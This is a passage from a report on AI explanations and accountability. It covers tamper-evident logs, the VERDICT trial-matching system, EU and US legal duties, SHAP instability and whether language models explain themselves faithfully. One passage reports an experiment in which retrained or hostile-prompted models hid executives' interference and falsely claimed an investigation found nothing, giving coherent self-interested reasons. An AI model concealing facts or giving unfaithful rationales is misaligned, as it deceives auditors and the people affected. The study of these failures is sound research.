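
h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) followed by c_i)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before. If someone rewrites the third entry, its stored fingerprint no longer matches, and correcting that fingerprint would create a mismatch with the fourth. But a person who controls the whole file could recalculate every fingerprint from the third onwards. To guard against that, the hospital would have to regularly give the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the hospital.

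### VERDICT

A log preserves the reasons that people saw, whatever their quality. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. VERDICT is designed to improve the reasons themselves by deriving them from the same calculation as the decision. It uses a language model to read the text and makes the decision with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

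Take an invented trial that accepts only patients who have stage IV cancer, have kidney function within a set range, and take no blood thinners. A patient has stage III cancer and healthy kidneys, and her record does not mention blood thinners. VERDICT handles her case in five steps:

1. The language model translates the trial's criteria into a formula: stage IV, and kidney function in range, and no blood thinners.
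2. It searches the record for each condition and marks what it finds as observed. Where the record is silent, it applies a written policy, such as "treat a medicine that the record does not mention as not taken", and marks the value as imputed. If no policy covers the gap, it marks the condition as unresolved.
3. The solver checks whether these facts can satisfy the formula. Stage III contradicts stage IV, so the patient is ineligible.
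4. A related solver finds the smallest set of facts whose change would reverse the decision. Here that is the cancer stage. If the solver has had to choose values for unresolved conditions, VERDICT reports them as assumptions.
5. The language model writes up the result for a clinician.

The facts found in step 4 are called pivotal conditions. They amount to a counterfactual explanation, except that the solver guarantees that changing them would reverse the decision, as long as the translation is right.

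#### Following a written policy

VERDICT's developers tested whether other systems, in which a language model makes the decision itself, would follow an explicit written policy on missing information. They gave two of these systems increasing amounts of help. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each system reached the decision the policy required.

| System and model | Record and criteria only | Policy added to the prompt | Verified facts added | Policy applied to each gap |
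|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMMatch, GPT-5-mini | 67.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 71.9 |
| LLMMatch, GPT-5 | 70.2 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| ZSPM, GPT-5-mini | 66.3 | 67.3 | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| ZSPM, GPT-5 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 81.1 |

Putting the policy in the prompt made little difference, and LLMMatch did slightly worse with it. Even when the researchers worked out how the policy applied to each gap, the systems departed from it in about a fifth to a quarter of cases or more. VERDICT always follows the policy once it has the right facts, because the solver cannot depart from it. GPT-5 was not reliably better than the smaller GPT-5-mini, but both are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may follow such policies more closely.

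The paper calls this property policy consistency. It differs from agreement between repeated runs, which a system could achieve while misreading the policy every time. The written policy is the better standard for equal treatment because it defines the relevant facts independently of the system.

One of the paper's examples shows why this matters to a patient. A 10-year-old boy had the symptoms of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and the trial's criteria set no age limit. LLMMatch rejected him, and its explanation was that nothing stated that the trial accepted children. By Schauer's reasoning, this explanation applies to every trial whose criteria don't mention age, so it would exclude children from all of them. VERDICT accepted the boy and listed points for staff to confirm, such as which medicines he took.

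#### Accuracy and flip rates

Using a solver did not make decisions less accurate. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, with GPT-4.1 as the language model, VERDICT was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 87.9 per cent for the best of four language-only systems. On another 363 pairs, the researchers compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system finds more of the eligible patients and lets in fewer ineligible ones. With GPT-5-mini, VERDICT scored 0.83, the best language-only system scored 0.78, and another system that used a solver scored 0.70. That last score suggests that a solver is not enough without careful handling of missing information. All the patient records were synthetic, and a panel of five GPT-5 judges, not doctors, supplied the correct answers for the 552 pairs.

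The researchers then tested whether the stated reasons for a rejection had determined the decision. They had one language model edit the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied, had another check the edit, and ran the matching system again. If the reasons were complete and correct, the decision should flip to "eligible". For the language-only systems, the flip rate ranged from 26.6 to 65.0 per cent. LLMMatch's decisions flipped 48.9 per cent of the time, and 57.7 per cent when it was prompted to list every change needed for eligibility.

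In Dix and colleagues' notation, each failure is a case where d_Y ≁ e_X[Y], with Y as the edited record. In practice, a patient deals with the stated obstacle, applies again and is refused again. Some failures may be due to invalid edits, because a clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80 per cent of them valid. The comparison also favours VERDICT, because its 100 per cent flip rate follows from a theorem about its logical formulas, while the other figures were measured on edited records.

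#### What the solver doesn't guarantee

The proof covers only the steps after translation. If the language model misses a diagnosis or misreads a criterion, the solver will reason correctly from the faulty translation and reach a wrong decision. VERDICT, running on GPT-5-mini, disagreed with the answer key on 59 of the 363 pairs, and the researchers traced the cause of each disagreement. Errors in translating the criteria caused 10 of them. Another 31 involved missing information, which the answer key seemed to treat differently from VERDICT's policy. In 14 more, the key counted patients as relevant to a trial although they did not strictly qualify. The proof also does not guarantee that the language model will translate the same record the same way twice.

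Translation errors are easier to find than errors in a free-form rationale, because a reader can compare each condition with the sentence it came from. But according to the paper, a solver's output may look authoritative even when the facts given to it are subtly wrong.

VERDICT's explanations can also change while its decisions stay fixed. Suppose a trial requires either a biopsy or a scan in the past year, and neither the record nor the policies contain information about either one. The solver can make the patient eligible by assuming either, and which it picks depends on how it searches. The same version of the solver will pick the same one again, but a newer version may not. A clinician might read that the decision assumed a biopsy and look for the biopsy report, while an auditor who regenerated VERDICT's report after a software upgrade might read that the decision assumed a scan.

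### What the law requires

No major law on AI decisions or credit seems to demand consistent explanations in so many words. Some come close by implication.

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

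Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the systems function and monitor them in use. Deployers, the organizations that use the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 lists what an entry must contain only for some biometric systems, so a log could satisfy it without including the explanation the operator saw.

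Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the system's output, and any changes the provider had planned at the time of the first conformity assessment. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The Act also requires them to have competence, training and authority. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody specifies who these people are.

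Article 86 gives a person adversely affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime, but it does not mention explanations. Articles 13 and 14 are a stronger basis for a duty to keep explanations consistent, since an overseer can hardly interpret an output correctly if the accompanying text describes a different version of the system. The outdated text on patient B's alert would be hard to defend under either article. Two different but true explanations of the same decision would probably be acceptable.

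American credit law is older and stricter about the content of reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle consumers who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons. The official commentary adds that these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. For consumer credit, lenders must generally keep the application, the other recorded information they used, and a copy of the stated reasons for 25 months. These records cover much of the auditor's list, although the retention rule does not mention the version of the scoring model.

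The commentary accepts more than one way of picking the principal reasons from a credit score. A lender may look for the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. The results can differ, as in this invented case:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
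| Income | 20 | 30 | 22 |
| Credit history | 15 | 20 | 24 |

Suppose a rejected credit applicant scores 10 points below the average for all applicants on income and 5 points below on credit history. A lender using that comparison would list income as the main reason. If the same applicant is 2 points below the average for those who just passed on income and 9 points below on credit history, a lender using that comparison would list credit history first. Regulation B allows either method, so a lender that switched between them could give two identical applicants different main reasons and comply both times. The regulation requires accurate reasons, and this ensures consistency only as long as the lender keeps the same model and method.

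Canada considered a similar standard in a bill that would have entitled people significantly affected by an automated prediction to "the reasons or principal factors" behind it (Babic and Cohen, 2024). The bill lapsed in 2025.

### Rationales as evidence

If a language model writes the explanation, even a complete and unaltered log may contain a rationalization written after the decision. Researchers disagree about how useful such a record is.

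Seck argues that institutions need a record of the reasoning made as it occurs, not a summary written afterwards. In his design, the system records each step in a ledger as it goes, and records its choice of the next step before taking it. He tested the system on 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to cover treatment. It decided 10 correctly, while two standard ways of prompting a language model got 6 and 5 right. Those two methods each made five or six errors that would have taken effect without human review, and Seck's system made none. The test is very small, and Seck built the system himself. He cites the AI Act's rule on logs in support, but that rule, Article 12, requires a record of events, which need not include reasoning.

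*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) defends rationales written after the fact. It treats accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can ask questions and pass judgement. The forum judges the explanation it hears because it has no access to anyone's inner workings. On this view, an AI's rationale can serve as testimony even if it does not report what caused the decision.

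To see what auditors could learn from models' explanations of their decisions, researchers trained three small language models on rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, using either the original rules or inverted ones that favoured self-interest. In one of the dilemmas they then gave the models, a model acting as an auditor had to choose whether to reveal that executives had interfered in a decision. The original LLaMA model revealed it and cited transparency. After training on the inverted rules, the model claimed that the investigation had found no problems and cited the risk to the company's reputation.

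Two researchers classified samples of the rationales without knowing which model had produced them. After the inverted training, 85 per cent of LLaMA's rationales appealed to self-interest. An auditor reading them could have noticed that something had gone wrong in training. The decisions alone might not have revealed this, because a model can also conceal information for legitimate reasons of confidentiality. But a hostile system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) had the same effect on the original LLaMA without retraining. A prompt stressing honesty and fairness eliminated the self-interested rationales, even in the version with inverted training. An auditor's record of the system version therefore has to include the prompt.

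In the same study, however, a model's mention of a moral rule did not predict whether it would obey the rule. The badly trained models also tended to give clear and coherent reasons for harmful choices, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that such reasons are harder to contest than vague or contradictory ones. Consistency can therefore make an auditor's work harder when the reasons are bad.

Human institutions have long relied on reasons written after the decision. Schauer describes the American legal realists' view that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support later, and he accepts that many judicial opinions are not fully candid. Courts hold judges to their published reasons anyway. Schauer's argument about commitment still applies because it depends on people relying on the published reason, whether or not that reason caused the decision.

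The comparison with judges has limits, though. A judge who has to justify a decision sometimes finds that it "will not write", meaning that she can't find adequate legal support for it, and she knows that lawyers will quote her words back at her. A language model can usually produce a plausible justification for either outcome. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that generative AI could supply overworked officials with recommendations and reasons that are ideal for rubber-stamping. If plausible reasons accompany sound and unsound decisions about equally often, then by the same Bayesian reasoning as before, they provide almost no evidence about whether a decision was sound. The commitment also binds the hospital or bank that shows the reason to people, not the model, and only if someone compares that reason with later cases.

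A rationale's value as evidence depends on what the auditor wants to know. The saved text is the best possible evidence of what the nurse had read, even if it is false. A large collection of rationales can also reveal a change in training or prompting, as in the LLaMA experiment. But a single rationale is weak evidence of what caused a single decision, given the flip rates of the language-only systems and other experiments on how truthfully language models explain themselves.

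Seck's ledger does not remove this weakness. A language model also writes much of the account of each step in his system, so the ledger can show when the text was written and whether anyone has since altered it, but not whether it describes what produced the result. To check that, an auditor has to change the stated reason in the input and run the case again, which she can do only while the hospital still has the version that made the decision.

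## Why a consistent explanation can be false and a true one can vary

If the hospital replaced every explanation on its alert screen with the sentence "The patient's readings triggered this alert," the text would be the same on every rerun, for every patient and after every update, so it would score perfectly on any measure of agreement. But a nurse could read it a thousand times without learning anything about how version 1 works.

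A more specific sentence could mislead her. If every alert came with the text "breathing rate high", the explanations would agree just as well, but they would be false because version 1 ignores breathing rate. Even perfect agreement between explanations cannot establish that they are faithful, because faithfulness depends on how an explanation relates to the system that made the decision.

Disagreement between two explanations doesn't prove that either is false. Two runs can give different reasons for the same alert, and both can be true.

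### One alert, two top reasons

Version 1 fires for patient A because lactate and heart rate are both high. SHAP divides the credit with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing gains among the players of a game:

score of feature i = sum over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In this formula, d is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the system's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Breathing rate never affects version 1, so we can leave it out and set d to 2. That leaves two orders. In each, the sign that comes second gets all the credit, so each sign averages 1/2, as in the earlier calculation.

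An exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) sets for each of d features, or 32,768 sets per feature when there are 16. Many tools therefore use a random sample. A tool that samples only one order gives all the credit to one sign, so two runs give different top reasons half the time.

Sampling more orders brings the two scores closer together, but the top-ranked sign still varies between runs. With 101 random orders, each score usually falls between 0.4 and 0.6. One sign always scores slightly higher, and it is equally likely to be either one, so two runs disagree about the top reason half the time. Running each sampled order backwards as well would give both signs exactly 1/2 every time in this example. But if the alert required three signs, the first and last in each sampled order would share the credit and the middle one would get none.

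The choice of comparison patients adds more randomness. The calculation so far has filled in unknown readings with normal values. SHAP tools often fill them in from a sample of other patients, called the background, and average the outputs. Let p be the share of background patients with high lactate, q the share with a high heart rate, and r the share with both. For patient A, the formula gives

lactate's score = ½ [(q − r) + (1 − p)]

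heart rate's score = ½ [(p − r) + (1 − q)]

The difference between the two scores is q − p, so the sign that is rarer in the background gets the higher score. Suppose 22 of 100 background patients have high lactate, 18 have a high heart rate and 5 have both. Lactate then scores 0.455 and heart rate 0.495. If the next sample has 18 with high lactate and 22 with a high heart rate, the scores swap. Each score changes by only 0.04, but the screen now shows a different top reason.

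Both top reasons are true, because Patient A would have had no alert if either lactate or heart rate had been normal. A nurse who sees only the top reason won't know that the alert required both to be abnormal.

### How often SHAP's reasons change

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens with trained models. Explanation multiplicity means that one decision has several valid but different explanations. In the paper's opening example, a model confidently refuses a loan. One run of SHAP gives the main reasons as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. Another run, with the same model and applicant, gives savings, current account status and credit history.

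The researchers trained five types of model on four datasets, two on credit, one on income and one on diabetes, ranging from 392 to 45,960 people. They gave SHAP 100 background cases, a common size in its official tutorials. For each test case, they ran the explanation five times and compared all ten pairs of runs. To separate the sources of variation, they either retrained the model and kept the explanation tool's settings, or kept the model and drew new background cases.

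To judge whether a disagreement was large, the researchers also calculated how far apart two rankings would be, on average, if chance had moved some features up or down in both. They calculated a similar reference level for the sizes of the scores. These levels depend on settings the researchers chose, so a disagreement above them isn't necessarily harmful or even statistically significant.

Almost no pair of runs disagreed about the sizes of the scores by more than the reference level. But for one type of neural network, disagreement about the top three features exceeded that level in 24 to 30 per cent of pairs on three of the datasets and 49 per cent on the fourth, a large credit dataset called Give Me Some Credit. A hospital that tracked only the sizes of scores would have concluded that its explanations were stable.

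The top feature was often steadier. On the diabetes data and the smaller credit dataset, the network's usual top feature stayed on top in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs. A method that picks background cases to represent the whole dataset reduced this to 32.0 per cent. Operators therefore can't assume that SHAP is stable or unstable in general, and someone has to measure its stability on their own system.

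An explanation can be unstable even when the model is confident in its prediction. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, confident predictions had the less stable explanations for several types of model. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when every feature has a small score, tiny fluctuations are enough to change the features' ranking.

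### Sampling, retraining and choice of method

On the two smaller datasets, retraining the model generally changed explanations more than drawing a new background did, but on the two larger ones, the background mattered more. The researchers couldn't fully control the random choice of feature sets inside SHAP, so some of the apparent effect of the background may come from that choice.

The remedy depends on the source of the variation. Sampling variation is noise around one answer, and more computation reduces it. Summarizing the data as 100 typical cases, with a method called K-means, takes less computation and gives nearly the same explanation every time. But Hwang and colleagues found that the K-means explanations were often the furthest from those calculated with all the training data as background. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, disagreement with the full calculation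 about the top three features exceeded the reference level in 89 per cent of comparisons for K-means, against 6 per cent for random backgrounds.

The typical cases need not be real people, so K-means compares the applicant with a population somewhat different from the bank's actual customers. The explanation is arguably correct for that comparison, but an operator who thinks it uses the actual customers would still be wrong, and rerunning it would not reveal the mistake.

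Retraining is different because it produces a new model, which may really work in another way. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, shows this with 10,000 simulated credit scores from a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × years of history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × missed payments − 100 × share of credit used

Several types of model predicted these scores with little error. The table shows the average size of each feature's SHAP score for three of these models.

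| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Missed payments | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 25.4 |
| Credit used | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 22.6 |

The support vector machine and the convolutional network rank missed payments above credit used, while the true formula ranks credit used higher. Li concludes that an organization should build a set of explanations rather than rely on one. But Li treats an explanation as faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data, and an operator who has to catch a model's errors needs an explanation that matches the model. If the bank uses the convolutional network and it gives missed payments too much weight, the explanation should show that.

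Li also proves that an explanation simpler than the system can fail when the data shift. Suppose the hospital alert has special rules for children, but the explanation on the screen leaves them out and predicts the wrong decision for half of all children. On a ward with few children, the explanation might be wrong for 1 per cent of patients. If additional children then take a fifth of the ward's places, it will be wrong for 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 per cent. A measure of explanation stability would not detect this increase, because neither the system nor the explanation has changed.

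Choice of method is a further source of variation, which Krishna and colleagues' data scientists knew well from their own work. Two methods can each agree with themselves on every rerun and still disagree with each other, so a consistency score for one method can't reveal the conflict. More computation won't remove it either, since the methods may be answering different questions. (Explanations also change when developers deliberately change the policy, which raises separate problems.)

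### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can misdescribe its own behaviour very consistently. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on simple predictions, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million given its floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. After each prediction, they asked the model to edit the description so that it would have given the opposite answer. They then showed the same model the edited description in a fresh conversation. Each of the three datasets contained every possible combination of its features, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, so they could also find the smallest change that would have worked.

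When there was no limit on how much the models could change, their counterfactuals nearly always worked but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house in the dataset, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. Such an answer doesn't show what smaller change would have been enough.

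When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On an income-prediction task, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change only about 15 per cent of the time.

The models' predictions may have been unstable, so that a counterfactual could be right on one run and wrong on the next. To check this, the researchers had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and mapped where Llama 3.3 70B switched from one answer to the other under each. Of the counterfactuals that had originally failed, 91.4 per cent failed under all 50. The model's behaviour was steady except close to the switching point, but its account of that behaviour was repeatedly wrong. This is a clear case of a stable failure, although the figure comes from one model and one task.

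The models' reasoning didn't seem to account for how they would respond. None of 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1 included an explicit attempt to predict the model's own answer, and the traces often read as if some other model would be judging the house. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

Larger models may do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, gave a similar test to ten models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, using film reviews and questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The share of counterfactuals that changed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The study couldn't apply the strictest part of the earlier test because the texts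 had too many possible edits for anyone to identify the smallest one.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the key evidence before editing the text. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that human annotators had marked, but they changed the models' answers less often. A developer who judged explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the less faithful ones.

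A single run can also mislead, because a language model may change both its answer and its explanation when given the same input again. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out this variation, and a fair test has to generate both more than once to account for it. Even then, these tests only compare the model's outputs with one another. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) cites an argument that they show self-consistency, while faithfulness depends on the computation inside the model. Self-consistency can be enough for an operator who wants to know what would change a decision, but an investigator who suspects a hidden cause may need evidence of faithfulness.

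One alternative is to make the explanation part of the computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with a layer that splits each prediction into contributions from human-readable concepts and a remainder. The contributions add up exactly to the score the model uses to choose its output. Its average on standard tests is within about 10 per cent of the average for similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The exact sum doesn't guarantee that each concept matches its label, which the developers test separately.

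### Whether self-explanations predict behaviour

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues (2026), who found that self-explanations from all 18 models helped other models predict the explaining model's behaviour. They then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. If a model has special access to its own workings, its own explanation should help more than the replacement.

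Self-explanations improved predictions slightly more than explanations from a substitute model without information about the original model's inner workings. Among the top three models from each of five model families, self-explanations delivered between 30.2 and 35.9 per cent of the possible improvement, depending on the family, while the substitutes' explanations delivered between 28.0 and 33.2 per cent, or roughly nine-tenths as much. Most of an explanation's predictive value seems to come from sensible reasoning about the case, with a small part coming from self-knowledge.

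The benefit also varied by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent of the possible improvement for predictions of diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. In predictions about whether breast cancer would return, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to mislead every predictor when the new case differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. A difference in how malignant the tumour was had no such effect, although malignancy influenced the decisions most. An operator would have had no obvious way to guess which changes made the explanations untrustworthy. Mayne and colleagues say their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

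Researchers still disagree about how much AI models know about themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, notes that models sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity. It also cites a study in which models were no better at predicting the randomness of their own outputs than that of other models' outputs. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own computations did so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations.

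Such training can go wrong. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained a model to report a signal inside itself. With ordinary training, the model learned a shortcut that gave the right report without using the signal. The researchers fixed this by altering the signal during training. Without this change, the reports would have looked accurate as long as the shortcut and the signal agreed.

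Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a language model deserves credit for explaining a decision only when its account tracks what produced the decision. Evidence that a model can predict decisions or write plausible rationales for them doesn't establish this, because it can predict a decision from correlations and write a rationale for a decision it already knows. A system that did both well could pass many of the usual tests without tracking what produced the decision. Wang is writing about models that explain people's decisions, but the same distinctions apply to models that explain their own.

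Wang asks researchers to rule out this combination by stating exactly what an account explains, comparing it with rivals that merely rationalize, choosing a test that suits the claim, and limiting the conclusion to the cases tested. The substitution experiment is such a comparison, and the rival account did almost as well. The standard should be easier to meet for AI systems than for people, because an auditor can change one input and rerun the same case.

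Tests that use language models as predictors have weaknesses too. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. Each classifier had labelled half of its test cases correctly and half incorrectly, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50 per cent of the time. Some predictors scored above 70 per cent without seeing any explanation or any example of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have guessed at least 40 per cent of its errors from general knowledge. Adding explanations made little difference.

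One remedy is to hide the category names, so that "surgeon" becomes "class 0" and the predictor has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues then tried a dummy explanation that only named the hidden category. It beat all the genuine concept-based explanations, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

### Fluent explanations and wrong answers

Most operators will never run such tests and will decide whether to believe the text just by reading it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students that show how much this decision depends on the task.

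In the first, 27 students solved visual puzzles by working out a missing panel. They answered alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent with the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence barely changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

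In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups each worked on ten puzzles. Four groups had help from an AI that was wrong on four of the ten. The researchers measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that students rejected and replaced with the right one. Students who saw a language model's explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors (16.2 per cent). Students who saw the AI's probability for each option recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent).

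The differences among the four groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Each group had only 20 students, and the researchers hadn't calculated beforehand how many they needed. The answers with explanations also came from a different AI system than the answers with probabilities. The result is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it isn't strong evidence that fluent text hides mistakes.

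In the third experiment, by contrast, explanations helped people recover from the AI's errors. Eighty students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong on four out of ten. They recovered from 47.5 per cent of its errors when they saw a language model's explanations, compared with 27.5 per cent when they saw only the AI's answers. With explanations, their accuracy was 72.5 per cent, higher than the AI's 60 per cent. The paper prints the same test statistic for error recovery and for accuracy, so one is probably a mistake.

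Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation suits a verbal problem. The student can compare each step of the argument with the question on the page, whereas with a visual puzzle she must translate the words back into shapes. The AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the experiments, so this is only one possible cause. A nurse reading "lactate and heart rate high" can check both readings, so her task is more like the law questions. But she can't tell from the readings alone whether the alert used them.

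In a larger experiment, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict other people's incomes or whether students would pass a course (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026). Participants followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutrally worded explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, explanations didn't change participants' confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI.

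None of these experiments varied how consistent the explanations were. But they suggest that people often can't tell from a good explanation whether the answer is right, so somebody else has to test the explanations before operators see them.

### Tests to report with a consistency score

The table shows what three different tests would catch when applied to five possible explanations for version 1 of the hospital alert. The last column shows whether each explanation, treated as a complete rule, correctly predicts no alert for patient B, who has high lactate, a normal heart rate and a high breathing rate.

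| Explanation on the screen | Do reruns agree? | Does making the stated reason normal stop patient C's alert? | Does it predict no alert for patient B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient's readings triggered this alert" | yes | it states no particular reading | it makes no prediction |
| "Breathing rate high" | yes | no | no |
| "Lactate high" | yes | yes | no |
| Top reason from one sampled order | half the time | yes | half the time |
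| "Lactate and heart rate high" | yes | yes | yes |

A consistency score alone would rank the first three explanations above the fourth, although the fourth is always true, if incomplete, and two of the others are empty or false. VERDICT's developers used the middle test when they edited patients' records. The test should also change readings that the explanation leaves out, because those changes shouldn't affect the decision if the explanation is complete.

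The prediction test needs a baseline, so a hospital should measure how well people predict the alert with the real explanations, with none, and with dummy explanations, such as a fixed sentence or a rationale from an unrelated model. If the dummy explanations help as much as the real ones, the real ones contain little information specific to the system. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the system was wrong, which are also the cases where a nurse most needs help.

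For feature attributions, the consistency score should cover both the order and the size of the attributions, and the hospital should check a sample of explanations against a much more thorough calculation. This check would reveal the problem with K-means, which no number of reruns would reveal. For language models, each test should repeat the decision as well as the explanation.

### One explanation or several

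When explanations differ only because of sampling, an operator gains nothing from seeing five versions. The tool should average the runs and present near-ties as ties, for example "lactate and heart rate, about equally". When two conditions are both necessary, as in version 1, an explanation that states both is better than one that states only one of them, and it is still short enough to read at a glance.

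Showing several explanations makes sense when each is true and they lead to different actions. A bank that refused a borrower might approve her if she earned more or asked for a smaller loan. She may be able to change only one of these, so the loan officer should see both. A nurse who suspects a loose sensor needs to know every reading that could have changed the decision, because any of them could be faulty.

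If the alternatives all lead to the same action, a single explanation saves time. Most of the intensive care staff Rahman and colleagues interviewed said they would go and review the patient whatever main reason the alert showed. I know of no experiment that has compared one explanation with several for operators under time pressure, so these recommendations rest on the logic of the task rather than on evidence.

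Choosing one explanation also gives power to whoever chooses it. Suppose an applicant's postcode appears among the top three reasons for refusal in some runs of SHAP and not in others. A bank could rerun the tool until the postcode dropped out and print that explanation, which would be valid and convenient for the bank. To prevent this, the bank should fix the method, the background data and the number of runs in advance and log them with each decision. In Hwang and colleagues' largest test, one explanation took about ten seconds on average, so an auditor who doubted a refusal could repeat the calculation twenty times in a little over three minutes.

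## The conflict between stable explanations and a policy that adapts

If a hospital never changed its alert, it could test one set of explanations thoroughly, and nurses would have to learn them only once. But the patients, the doctors' habits and the rules around the alert would keep changing, so the alert would gradually get worse at finding patients in danger. Updating the alert restores its accuracy but makes some of the old explanations wrong.

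### Why systems have to change

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several sources of dataset shift. A hospital may replace its records software, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier people may move into a poor district and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, after which people who would have stayed at home come in for tests. In the invented hospital, the doctors caused the shift when they began prescribing a drug that slows the heart.

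Developers also change systems when the data have not shifted. Someone may discover a type of patient that the system misses, or the hospital may adopt a new written policy on who needs urgent review. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, list changes that can matter under the EU's AI Act, including responses to newly observed failures, new alarm thresholds, software library upgrades and redesigned screens. Some of these do not change the trained model but still affect what the operator sees.

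### What freezing a system costs

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much performance a model loses when it is frozen, using records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model used what a nurse records on arrival to estimate each child's chance of admission, and these chances were added up to forecast the beds needed that day. The researchers trained the model on one year of visits and replayed the next five. They left one copy unchanged and retrained the others at intervals ranging from a week to three years.

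In 2019, the frozen copy's forecast was wrong by an average of 2.73 beds a day. By 2024, the error grew to 10.6 beds, in a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day. The copy that was retrained weekly was wrong by about 1.8 beds that year. Monthly retraining worked nearly as well as weekly retraining over the five years.

The main problem with the frozen copy was that it increasingly underestimated how many children would need a bed. It still ranked children by risk fairly well, with its AUC falling only from 0.852 to 0.799, so a hospital that monitored only AUC might have seen little reason to worry.

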